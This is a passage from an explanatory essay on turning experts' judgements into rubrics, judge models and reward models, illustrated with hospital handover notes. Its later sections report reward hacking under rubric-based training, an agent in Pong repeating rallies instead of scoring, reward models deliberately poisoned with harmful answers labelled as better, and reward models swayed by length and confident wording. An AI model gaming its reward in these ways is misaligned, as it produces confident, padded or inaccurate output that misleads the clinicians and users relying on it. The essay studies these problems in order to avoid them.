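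The experts were also inconsistent. When they scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest had moved by one point. Lin and colleagues don't say how many scores they compared, and it could have been as few as eight. But if experts often change their own scores, a model that must match the first score exactly will look worse than it is. The hospital should have its nurses judge some notes twice before it blames the model or the criteria.

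### When a formula beats the expert

Inconsistency also explains one of the stranger findings in this field, which is that a simple formula fitted to an expert's judgements can be more accurate than the expert. The *lens model* shows how. It treats the cues as a lens through which a judge tries to see something she can't observe directly, such as how well a note will serve the night nurse. Hammond, Hursch and Todd published its basic equation in 1964, and Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, uses a version by Tucker:

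rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Here are the symbols, with their values for the eight notes:

- **rₐ** is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between her scores and the outcomes. For the nurse, it is 0.882.
- **Rₑ** is the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum of the cues for predicting them. It is 0.943.
- **Rₛ** is the correlation between the judge's scores and the best weighted sum of the cues for predicting those. It is 0.926.
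- **G** is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It shows how well her weights match the weights that work, and is 0.866.
- **C** is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It is 1 here.

The first part of the equation is 0.866 × 0.943 × 0.926 = 0.756. The second is 1 × 0.333 × 0.378 = 0.126, and their sum is 0.882.

The second part comes from a combination the formula misses. Measurements add 4 points to the nurse's score only if the note also says what to watch for. The night nurses' decisions show a similar pattern, so her departures from the formula make her more accurate. C reaches its maximum of 1 only because the invented data contain no noise.

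If the hospital replaced the nurse with her own formula, accuracy would be G × Rₑ, or 0.816, which is lower than hers. If her departures from the formula had instead been slips caused by tiredness and unrelated to the outcomes, C would be 0 and her accuracy would fall to 0.756. The formula would then be more accurate than she was, because it would use her weights without making her slips.

Goldberg tested this with 29 clinical psychologists who had judged whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic, using only the patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. Goldberg compared their judgements with the patients' actual diagnoses. The psychologists' average accuracy was 0.28, while the formulas fitted to their judgements averaged 0.31, and 25 of the 29 psychologists were less accurate than their own formulas. When Goldberg fitted each formula to a tenth of the patients and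 tested it on the rest, the formula was still more accurate than the psychologist 72% of the time. Average C was only 0.08, so the psychologists' departures from their formulas contained little useful insight.

The advantage was small, though, and averaging all 29 psychologists' judgements did better, at 0.35. Averaging also removes individual slips, and a formula fitted to the average did slightly worse than the average itself, at 0.33. A hospital with several nurses available might therefore gain more by averaging their scores than by modelling one of them. Goldberg points out that averaging takes much more of the experts' time, because every expert has to judge every case.

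The exact weights may matter less than the choice of cues. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* discusses formulas that give every cue the same weight, including one used to help choose a bullet for the Denver police. For a rubric, this suggests spending more effort on finding missing criteria than on deciding whether a criterion deserves three points or four.

### Whether the judgement deserves copying

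An accurate account of how an expert judges doesn't show that she judges well. A formula fitted to her judgments removes her occasional slips but keeps her mistaken beliefs. If every nurse on a ward wrongly thought that a confident tone was a sign of a good note, then a formula, a rubric and a reward model based on their judgments could all give confident notes higher scores.

In 2009, Daniel Kahneman, who had studied errors in judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied fire commanders whose judgement seemed very good, wrote an article about when to trust an expert's intuition. They agreed that the environment must be regular enough for cues to predict what happens, and that the expert must have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn those cues. They also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

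Nurses probably meet both conditions when they judge how ill a patient is. Illnesses often follow recognisable patterns, and a nurse usually finds out within hours whether her worry was justified. She may get much less feedback on the handover notes she writes, because she goes home and may never hear whether they helped. The night nurse who relies on a note soon learns what it left out, so the hospital should interview the people who read the notes as well as those who write them. The experts who scored business proposals were in a harder position, since it can take years to learn whether an idea was good, and most of the proposals will never become businesses.

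For some criteria, no later outcome can settle who is right. If the senior nurses want notes to refer to patients respectfully, their preference is the standard, and the hospital only has to find out what they mean by "respectfully".

When outcomes are available, the hospital can use them to choose between an expert's explanation and her verdicts. In the eight notes, the weights that best predict good decisions are 50% for including what to watch for, 50% for measurements and nothing for length. The nurse's stated weights are closer to these than her fitted ones are, so her explanation would make a better rubric than her verdicts, even though it describes those verdicts inaccurately. But the night nurses had time to read in the simulation. On a real ward, they read notes standing up in under a minute, so her dislike of long notes might be right there.

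## From expert testimony to a written specification

The hospital now has interviews, transcripts and grids, but no specification. Somebody has to turn this testimony into criteria that a developer can use to train and test a model. The hospital then has to check that other nurses, and eventually a judge model, apply those criteria as their authors intended.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, whose business is this kind of evaluation, used expert interviews to build judge models. The company spent several hundred hours interviewing experts such as former intelligence directors, hospital leaders and finance executives. The interviewers adapted cognitive task analysis, a family of methods that includes the critical decision method. They showed the experts AI outputs and asked about cues, comparisons and what would have changed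 their minds.

### Merging remarks into criteria

Different nurses often express the same standard in different words. One said note D had no numbers, another asked "where's her pulse?", and a third named the construct "gives measurements / gives none". If these were merged into "gives the key measurements", note B would pass easily, but the nurse in the interview wanted measurements to back up any claim that the patient was well. So it helps to keep the original remarks attached to each draft criterion and to ask the nurses who made them whether the draft is what they meant.

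A small group of in-house experts at Forum AI did the merging and noticed that people from different professions followed roughly the same steps. An expert first decided what kind of answer the question called for, then checked how the answer handled the question's premises, looked for signs of quality specific to the field, and finally judged the answer as a whole. For political neutrality, the result was a flowchart, because what counts as neutral depends on the question. For example, if a user asks for the case for one side, it is neutral to make that case and a failure to refuse.

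Handover notes probably need a flowchart too, since nurses want the notes to include warning signs for some patients but not others. Its questions about the patient would come before those about the note.

In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) recommend that each criterion test the smallest *meaningful* unit. They warn against taking literally the usual advice that each criterion should test only one thing. Suppose the hospital splits "says correctly what has changed" into "mentions heart rate", "mentions urine" and "gives a time". A note that wrongly says the patient's heart rate has fallen since noon and her urine is back to normal would pass all three.

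Criteria that combine several requirements cause a different problem, because a judge model may credit a response that meets only some of them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 53,447 cases in which a judge model marked a criterion as met and three stronger models all marked it as unmet. In 36% of these cases, the response met only part of a multi-part criterion. So "Says what to watch for and whom to call" should probably be two criteria, since each half is useful without the other.

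Each criterion also needs a scale and some examples. Forum AI's raters choose from a fixed set of answers and write down their reasons, and its neutrality rules come with examples that pass and fail. One of the hospital's criteria might look like this:

> **Supported reassurance.** If the note states or implies that the patient is well, it gives the measurements that show this. (Yes / No / Doesn't apply) "Comfortable. Heart rate 78, passing urine normally, belly soft" passes. "Recovering as expected, no concerns" fails, and so does "Heart rate 108. No concerns."

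The last example matters most, because a reader who had seen only the other two might think that any number would do.

### Measuring agreement between experts

Nurses who didn't help to write the criteria now apply them to the same notes, without seeing one another's answers. How often they agree is the simplest measure of success, but it can mislead when nearly every note passes, because two nurses who tick "yes" without reading will agree nearly every time.

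*Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for this:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ, the observed disagreement, is how often two ratings of the same note differ. Dₑ, the disagreement expected by chance, is how often two ratings drawn at random from all the notes would differ. Alpha is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

Suppose two nurses apply the reassurance criterion to ten notes. Both say "yes" to six notes, both say "no" to two, and they disagree on the other two. The observed disagreement is 2/10, or 0.2. Of their 20 ratings, 14 are "yes" and 6 are "no". The chance that two ratings drawn at random from those 20 will differ is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 0.442. So alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.442, which is 0.55.

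That is a poor result, even though the two people agreed on 80% of the notes. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8, draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.8, and discard anything lower.

Now suppose that both nurses say "yes" to eight notes and split on the other two. They still agree on 80% of the notes, but the ratings now include 18 "yes" and only 2 "no", so the expected disagreement falls to 0.189 and alpha to −0.06. The nurses have never agreed that a note failed, so there is no evidence that they share a standard for failure. The hospital should include enough bad notes in the set, just as Forum AI added extra examples of rare categories.

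Alpha also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings. On a graded scale, it can give small disagreements less weight than large ones.

### What disagreement means

A low alpha shows that the nurses disagree but not why. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) distinguish between disagreements caused by vague criteria, overlapping categories and legitimate differences of opinion.

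Procurement experts designed a scheme for sorting sentences in commercial documents by the kind of benefit or requirement they described. Five language models applied its nine yes/no criteria to 4,699 sentences. Most of the disagreement came from a few criteria. One of the worst was whether a sentence stated a mandatory requirement. The models split three to two on 38% of the sentences that at least one of them marked as meeting this criterion. The criterion didn't specify whether "mandatory" meant required by law, by contract or for practical reasons, so someone has to decide which it means and write that down.

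The other main problem, which clearer wording wouldn't have solved, was that the scheme allowed only one category per sentence. A sentence like "This runs 10× faster and feels intuitive" belongs under both performance and user experience, and about 45% of the sentences that fitted any category fitted at least two. Such a scheme needs either a rule for choosing between categories or permission to assign more than one.

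Rair and colleagues then asked five human experts to label 500 items. The experts split most often between the two categories that the models had most often assigned together. Models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence, but the hospital could use a panel of them to check cheaply for vague criteria before any nurse spends time on them.

If the nurses disagree about whether a note is "short", the criterion may be vague. One nurse may be counting words, while another means that she could read the note standing up. If they agree that a note is long and complete but disagree about whether to accept it, the specification doesn't rank brevity against completeness.

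Senior nurses would have a real difference of opinion if, for example, some wanted a note to pass on a hunch, such as "I just don't like the look of her", and others thought this alarmed the night shift for no reason. Rewording the criterion would not make them agree, because they already understand each other. To find out whether a disagreement is of this kind, the hospital can rewrite the criterion and have the same nurses rate new notes. If the same nurses end up on the same sides, the wording probably wasn't the problem.

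At Forum AI, a senior expert settles ordinary disagreements, and the company revises the criterion when disagreements persist. When experts differ for good reasons, which Goldfarb and colleagues call "reasonable pluralism", a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary.

A vote produces one label per case, which is convenient for training but doesn't record how much the experts disagreed or who was outvoted. A three-to-two decision gets the same label as a unanimous one, so the judge model learns to treat a contested note as a clear case. If three day nurses always outvote two night nurses, the specification will favor the people who write the notes over the people who have to read them.

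Voting on each criterion separately can produce a verdict that most voters reject. Suppose a note has to meet two criteria. One nurse thinks it meets both, another thinks it meets only the first, and a third thinks it meets only the second. Each criterion gets two votes out of three, so the note passes, although two of the three nurses would have sent it back.

Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that single labels can hide meaningful ambiguity and plan to mark contested cases in future. The hospital could keep every nurse's vote and role. Where a real difference remains, it could write separate standards for different wards, or leave the point out of the rubric and accept either kind of note.

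### Criteria that change during grading

The nurses may also disagree with their own earlier verdicts. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine people experienced in building language-model products grade a model's attempts to pick out well-known people, companies and other entities from tweets. The participants' criteria changed as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*.

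Some participants added criteria when they saw a new type of bad output. Some also reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two of them first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One of these two twice gave a bad grade to an output despite not thinking it was bad, just to be consistent with earlier grades.

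Participants needed criteria to grade, but they could discover those criteria only by grading, so a single round of elicitation is rarely enough. An expert who recognises faults only on sight can't list them in advance, and a new model may produce faults nobody has seen before.

The participants were developers working on a simple task for up to 40 minutes, so experts with long-established standards might have changed their criteria less. But *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that domain experts also refined and added criteria after seeing outputs, especially criteria about formatting and readability. It raises the question of whether they were changing their criteria or just reacting to the particular outputs they saw.

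A nurse's standards may seem to change as she reviews notes, and the hospital needs to know why. If she sees a note addressed to the patient and adds that notes should address the night nurse, she has probably found a standard she always had. But if she stops minding that times are missing after reading forty notes without them, she may have just got used to the model. One way to check is to show her some of the first notes again at the end, mixed with good notes by human colleagues. If she now accepts a note she had rejected, she can say which verdict she stands by.

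Whenever a criterion changes, somebody has to regrade the earlier notes. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, but the hospital can still keep one version fixed for a round of testing and revise it when the notes change.

### Building a gold set and fitting a judge

Once the nurses apply the criteria consistently, they label a *gold set*, a collection of notes with the verdicts that the judge model should reproduce. Engineers use part of it to improve the judge and keep the rest for a final test. They give the judge the criteria and examples, see where its verdicts differ from the nurses', change its instructions, and try again. *Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also shows the judge a response that experts have already graded, along with the experts' reasons for the grade.

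At Forum AI, the standards are fixed by this point and engineers may change only the judge. Otherwise they could easily improve agreement by redefining a criterion as whatever the judge can detect.

The first attempt at a specification may be poor. In *Transforming Expert Insight into Scalable AI Assessment*, Choma, Sankaranarayanan and Cherukuri built a judge for workplace training materials at Amazon, using criteria that a language model had drafted from experts' feedback. Across 60 expert ratings of 13 samples, the judge's scores correlated at only 0.31 with the experts' and were slightly too generous. This was a starting point for revision. The researchers also argue that the more closely experts agree with one another, the more closely a judge should have to agree with them.

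A judge that agrees well with experts overall may still make little use of the criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this by reversing the meaning of the criteria while keeping the responses the same. A judge that followed the criteria would have reversed every verdict, but the one tested reversed only 17% of its verdicts on responses from a Gemma model and 32% on those from a LLaMA model. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but the researchers checked them by hand, and faulty criteria are unlikely to explain such low figures.

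Mehta and colleagues test each criterion before using it. The person who wrote the criterion grades a response by hand and checks that the judge gives the same verdict, then edits the response so that the correct verdict changes and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the judge flagged "his heart" as a violation. The criterion's author fixed this by defining alliteration more precisely. The hospital could take the note that passes the reassurance criterion, delete its measurements, and check whether the judge then fails it.

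### Forum AI's results

Forum AI first tried its method on AI answers about the news. For each standard, two experts who hadn't helped develop it labelled the same items, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The company then compared the judge with the resulting consensus on cases it had set aside for testing.

| Standard | Agreement between experts (alpha) | Judge against consensus (F1) |
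|---|---|---|
| Type of source, from six categories | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way a non-neutral answer leans | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The top two rows together make up "source quality", so the figures 0.83 and 0.69 describe agreement on two different questions, not results for two different experts. The same is true of the judge's 0.81 and 0.97.

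*F1* combines precision, the share of the judge's flags that are correct, with recall, the share of cases needing a flag that the judge flagged. If a judge flags ten sources, eight of them correctly, and misses four others, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.67, and its F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.67 / (0.8 + 0.67), or 0.73. The table gives the average F1 over all categories, with common categories weighted more heavily.

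The second row doesn't show that the judge is more reliable than the experts, because F1 isn't corrected for chance. If one source in twenty were state-controlled, a judge that never flagged anything would score about 0.93 on this average. Forum AI's judge still scored 0.95 with both categories counted equally, so it must have caught most of the state-controlled sources.

Three of the four standards reached Forum AI's target for agreement between experts, an alpha of at least 0.67. But the true figures for state control and neutrality could be below the target, because their 95% confidence intervals run from 0.52 to 0.83 and from 0.60 to 0.83. On the cases used to tune the judge, the experts' alpha for state control was 0.93. Goldfarb and colleagues attribute the wide interval for state control on the test to the small number of state-controlled sources it contained.

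They also compared their source-quality judge with two built without expert guidance. For these, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex each wrote a rubric from a short task description and some examples. The expert-guided judge, which also used Claude Code, produced rankings that matched the experts' much more closely, with a correlation of 0.76 against 0.27 for Claude Code alone and 0.59 for Codex. It was also much better at spotting bad sources (a kappa of 0.79 against 0.03 and 0.30). On the sourcing of whole answers, however, its correlation with the experts was only 0.37.

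Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that encoding expert reasoning is the critical step, but their comparison doesn't isolate what the interviews contributed. The expert-guided judge had the experts' definitions and was tuned repeatedly against their labels, while the other two judges had no labels and one round of revision. The experts' categories also determined what counted as a bad source. Labelled examples alone, or a page of definitions that one expert wrote in an afternoon, might have closed much of the gap. A better test would give every judge the same labelled examples but give only some judges the standards from the interviews. Goldfarb and colleagues plan experiments to separate the effects of the different kinds of expert input.

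### When experts don't have time to rate

Forum AI was able to pay experts to label hundreds of items. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-week study of a team with fewer resources. The team's three developers had help from their university's teaching consultants in building a chatbot to advise university instructors on teaching.

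The developers first drafted criteria from online guidance but found them too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts. The experts made the criteria more descriptive, but often lost track of whether they were supposed to judge the chatbot or the criteria. They also noticed where the judge model's scores differed from their own. But the experts couldn't change a criterion and immediately see new scores, so they mostly made small edits.

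The developers next asked experts to rate the chatbot's conversations, which meant reading each one in full, deciding which criteria applied, and giving a rating and a justification. This soon proved too tedious, so the developers did the rating themselves, reasoning that the workshops had taught them how the experts would apply the criteria. They also used a judge model and adjusted its instructions until its rankings were closer to the experts' and their own.

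This was a reasonable way to save time, but the developers' ratings can reflect only what they understood. If they misread a criterion, the judge could learn the same mistake and match their ratings perfectly.

The developers also suspected that a criterion was unimportant if most outputs got perfect scores on it. Treating such a criterion as unimportant makes sense when comparing two models, but it would be risky in a specification. Every note may currently give the patient's name, but a model might start leaving it out if training no longer rewards it.

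The hospital has an easier task because a handover note is quicker to read than a long conversation. It could also ask each nurse about one criterion at a time and give her mainly the notes on which the judge and the developers disagree. She would still need to see a random sample of the other notes, in case the judge and the developers are wrong in the same way.

### Turning a rubric into a reward

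To train a model on a rubric, the developer has to combine the judge's verdicts into one number. In *Xpertbench*, experts give each criterion a weight from 1 to 10, and a response's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all of them. Mahmoud and colleagues give a version that also allows penalties:

reward = (weights of good features present + sizes of penalties avoided) / (sum of all weights and penalties)

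In the hospital's original rubric, the weights and the penalty for unsupported reassurance add up to 11.

| Note | What changed | What to watch for | Penalty avoided | Reward | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1.00 | +0.45 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0.73 | +0.18 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.45 | −0.09 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.55 |

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several notes about the same patient and the judge scores each one. Training then makes the model more likely to write notes like those that scored above the group's average, and less likely to write notes like the others. If these four notes were the group, the model would learn to write notes more like A and C. A blank note would score 0.45, the same as B, because it contains no false reassurance.

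Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a model in this way on medical questions, with 16 responses to each. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by doctors. It scored up to a relative 31% higher than a model trained on a judge's overall ratings without a rubric. Results were best when the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating, instead of the criteria being added up with fixed weights. A judge that rates the whole response can take account of combinations of criteria.

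The experts didn't need to write the criteria themselves. In a further test, a model trained on doctors' rubrics scored 34.8%, and one trained on rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers scored 35.9%. When the language model wrote the rubrics without reference answers, the score fell to 32.0%.

In a more recent study, Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, which supplies expert data to AI developers, had experts write 10 to 40 criteria for each of 1,000 tasks, mostly in business writing and planning. After a small model was trained on these, the share of criteria it met on unseen tasks rose by 15.5 percentage points, and its scores on two outside tests rose by 8.4 and 10.1 points. These figures compare the model before and after training, so they don't show that experts' criteria work better than criteria written by a language model would.

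A higher rubric score doesn't always mean a better response. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models on medical and science questions, rewarding them for the rubric criteria a judge model said they met, and had three stronger models check the judge's decisions. When a weaker judge supplied the rewards in the medical training, the share of newly credited criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

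But a better judge didn't solve the whole problem. The three stronger models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise, probably because about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something and only about 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. A language model had generated these rubrics, but HealthBench's doctors also put 76% of the weight on things to include.

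The hospital could easily make the same mistake, since it is easier for nurses to list what a note should contain than every way it could go wrong. The nurse who scored eight notes cared far more about length than she said. A rubric based on her stated weights would do little to stop the model from writing longer and longer notes, so the hospital should include a penalty for length. It should also show nurses pairs of notes from before and after training, without the rubric, and ask which they would rather read at the start of a shift.

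## Learning from pairwise comparisons

A nurse can say which of two notes she would rather read at the start of a shift without having to explain her choice. With enough of these choices, the hospital can train a reward model instead of writing a rubric. The training uses only her choices, so it doesn't matter whether she could explain them accurately.

### From choices to scores

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out how to build a measurement scale from such choices. He assumed that the impression a thing makes on someone varies a little each time, so a person comparing two similar weights will sometimes pick the wrong one as heavier. This happens more often the closer the weights are, so how often each is picked shows how far apart they are. The same reasoning works for qualities that no instrument can measure, such as beauty.

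Most reward models use a version that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each note has a score, r, and only the difference between two scores affects the choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If the nurses choose A over B 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1, and the difference in scores is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39.

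The hospital can also check the formula's predictions. Suppose the nurses prefer A to C by 4 to 1, and C to B by 4 to 1. The two score differences add up to 2.77, which means odds of 16 to 1, so the nurses should choose A over B about 94% of the time. If they don't, a single score per note can't fully describe what they want.

To build a reward model, engineers usually take a trained language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe this step and the training that follows. For each pair, the training loss is

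loss = −ln P(chosen note preferred to rejected note)

The loss is small when the reward model gives a high probability to the nurse's choice. Suppose ten nurses compare notes A and B, and eight choose A. If the reward model scores the notes equally, the average loss is 0.69. If it scores A higher by 1.39, the loss falls to 0.50. If it scores A higher by 3, the loss rises to 0.65 because the model gives too low a probability to B, which two nurses chose. Training therefore moves the difference in scores toward 1.39, where the average loss is lowest.

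When developers train the note-writing model on these scores, they usually penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, trains the writing model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

### The backflip experiment

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought this method into modern AI with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which did not involve language. They wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. People can easily recognise a backflip, but it is hard to write a formula that rewards one based on the robot's positions and speeds.

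The robot first moved more or less at random. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and trained the robot to score well on it, while the person kept comparing new clips. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time.

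The formula also sets no limit on the gap between two scores when everyone agrees. If every nurse chooses A over D, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. Under that assumption, an 80% preference corresponds to a score difference of ln 5, or 1.61, because some of the votes for the losing clip were probably mistakes.

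### What the choices leave open

The reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between notes' scores, so adding 100 points to every score would leave them unchanged. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and the hospital can't tell from them which notes are good enough to use. The model may correctly score B above D when the nurses would send both back. Nurses also compare notes about the same patient, so their choices don't show whether a note that scores 3 for one patient is better than a note that scores 2 for another.

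Each answer also carries little information. A choice between two notes provides at most one bit, the amount in a fair coin toss, and less if the answer was predictable. Four notes can be ranked in 24 ways, so even a nurse who never made a mistake might need five comparisons to rank them, and at least 215 to rank 50 notes. *ProMedical* (2026), a study of how to train medical models, argues that a binary choice doesn't show how strong a preference is or the reasons for it, such as a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. The hospital would learn more about note D from the comment "It had no numbers" than from a dozen votes against it.

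When experts differ, the reward model learns a blend of their preferences. Suppose half the nurses nearly always want a note to pass on a hunch and the other half nearly always don't. Their combined choices split 50–50, so the model scores notes with and without the hunch equally, as it would if none of the nurses cared. Liu and colleagues treat such disagreement as one of the main statistical problems of the method. The hospital could train a separate reward model for each group, but only if it recorded who made each choice.

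Scores are least reliable for notes unlike any that the nurses compared. Christiano and colleagues found a similar problem when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. In the video game Pong, the trained system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. The early clips hadn't included play good enough to show what was wrong with this strategy. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the system's behaviour changes.

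*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) gives a more alarming example. Reward models trained on just 1,000 pairs of medical answers, in which the harmful answer was marked as better, scored the harmful answer higher in 86% of pairs on other subjects, including law and sport. With financial pairs the figure was 95%. The training labels were deliberately bad, so this isn't what would happen with the nurses' choices. But it shows that what a reward model learns from a narrow set of comparisons can affect its scores in areas where nobody has checked them. If the hospital collects comparisons only on the surgical ward, it shouldn't assume that the scores mean anything in psychiatry.

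### Comparing and rating

The hospital could avoid some of these problems by asking nurses to score each note from 1 to 5, which would show whether a note was acceptable. But people use such scales differently, so one nurse's 3 may be another's 4.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how differently experts use a rating scale. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting judged 150 works, with five experts for each of three categories. Each expert first rated the paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique, then compared the same paintings in pairs after two days' rest. The average rating ranged from 2.30 for the harshest expert to 3.65 for the most generous, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%.

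The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons than when they came from ratings. Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone ranks the items identically, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The gap tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception, which suggests comparing helps most with standards that are hardest to state.

Part of the advantage may come from practice, because the experts already knew the paintings by the time they compared them. The individual choices were also much less consistent than the rankings, which became reliable by combining many choices. Krippendorff's alpha for single comparisons was 0.37, far below the usual minimum of 0.667. The ratings had an even lower alpha (0.31) when the researchers converted them into choices between the same pairs.

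The comparisons also took much longer than the ratings, about 108 expert-hours in total compared with about 7. The researchers could have collected ratings from about 15 experts in the time one expert spent comparing, but they didn't test which would have produced the better ranking.

They did find the ratings useful for fixing the scale. For each quality, they set fixed points using a few paintings that the experts had rated almost identically, while the comparisons determined the order. Two ways of calculating the scores then gave nearly the same results, but without the fixed points the results diverged. The hospital could similarly have nurses rate a few notes as "just acceptable" or "send back", which would give a reward model's scores a threshold.

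### Ranking exam scripts without criteria

Education researchers have tested comparisons on "conceptual understanding", a standard that is hard to write down. In *Peer assessment without assessment criteria* (2014), Jones and Alcock asked first-year mathematics students to explain the properties of an unusual function in words, symbols or diagrams. Judges then saw pairs of scripts and decided which showed better conceptual understanding, with no marking scheme.

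Two separate groups of experts produced rankings of the 168 scripts that correlated at 0.86. The students also judged the scripts, and the rankings from two groups of them correlated at 0.72. In a related experiment by Jones and Wheadon (2015), comparisons again gave acceptable results without criteria, while judging each piece of work on its own gave poor ones.

Jones and Alcock added a third kind of judge, postgraduates in the social sciences who had never studied calculus. They couldn't follow the mathematics, yet their ranking correlated with the experts' at 0.64. They seem to have relied on length, neatness and layout. The size of the scanned file, a rough measure of how much a student had written, correlated at 0.45 with both the experts' ranking and the novices'.

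The novices were also the most consistent judges in the study, with an internal reliability of 0.97, against 0.93 and 0.89 for the two groups of experts. So high reliability doesn't show that the judges are judging the right thing. If the hospital had its accounts staff compare the notes, they might agree closely with one another and still choose D.

Students accidentally saw their own script in 29 of the comparisons and chose it every time, so nurses should probably not judge pairs that include their own notes.

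In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) analysed 101 sets of comparisons from many fields and concluded that about ten comparisons per item are generally enough. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, where earlier researchers had accepted 0.7. Their figures apply to ranking a fixed set of items. A reward model needs many more comparisons because it has to score notes that nobody has compared.

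### How length can win

The novices had no access to what the experts were judging, so they used something that correlated with it. A reward model can do the same. Suppose the hospital asks only about pairs like A and C, in which one note says what to watch for and the other doesn't. The better note is usually longer because warnings add words. A has 29 words and C has 15.

Imagine a simple reward model that gives points for including a warning and for every 14 words beyond the length of C. If the nurses choose A 80% of the time, the two kinds of points must add up to 1.39, but nothing determines how that total is split between them. Suppose note D, with its three fluent paragraphs, has 155 words.

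| Points for a warning | Points per extra 14 words | Score of A | Score of C | Score of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 0.14 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0 | 6.93 |

All three versions fit the nurses' choices equally well. In the second, length accounts for only a tenth of the score difference between A and C, yet D scores as high as A. In the third, the reward model predicts that nurses would choose D over A 99.6% of the time. A note-writing model trained on it would learn to write notes like D.

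The hospital would struggle to notice, because all three versions of the reward model would do equally well if it tested them on more pairs like A and C. Inspecting the model's internals wouldn't help much either, because a real reward model doesn't have a labelled weight for length. It calculates its score from thousands of unlabelled numbers, 4,096 in some fairly small models.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Selective Tie Learning* that collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because the accidental cue predicts the winner in those too. They add pairs of equal quality that differ only in the cue, and label each version the winner half the time. For example, the hospital could pair note A with a padded version of A. Fitting such a pair requires giving both versions the same score. This pushes the points for length towards zero, so the scores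 must depend on the warning to match the nurses' choices.

A pair like this has no effect if the reward model already scores the two versions equally. Moya and colleagues therefore selected the pairs with the largest gap in scores, and got a similar improvement with fewer pairs than random selection needed. But, as with other minimal pairs, somebody first has to suspect that the cue affects the scores. The cue also has to be one that doesn't matter. The senior nurse who scored eight notes cared about length more than she realised, so she would probably prefer A to a padded version of A, and labelling them as equal would train the reward model to ignore something she cares about.

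### Reward models in practice

Reward models still respond to accidental cues after years of work on removing them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark. They had a language model lengthen correct answers to school mathematics problems while keeping them correct. An older reward model scored the longer versions higher. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, scored the shorter versions higher, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

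The reward models' accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer. All five models scored a confident wrong answer above a hesitant wrong one. This tendency is a problem for judging handover notes, since note D is wrong but confidently worded.

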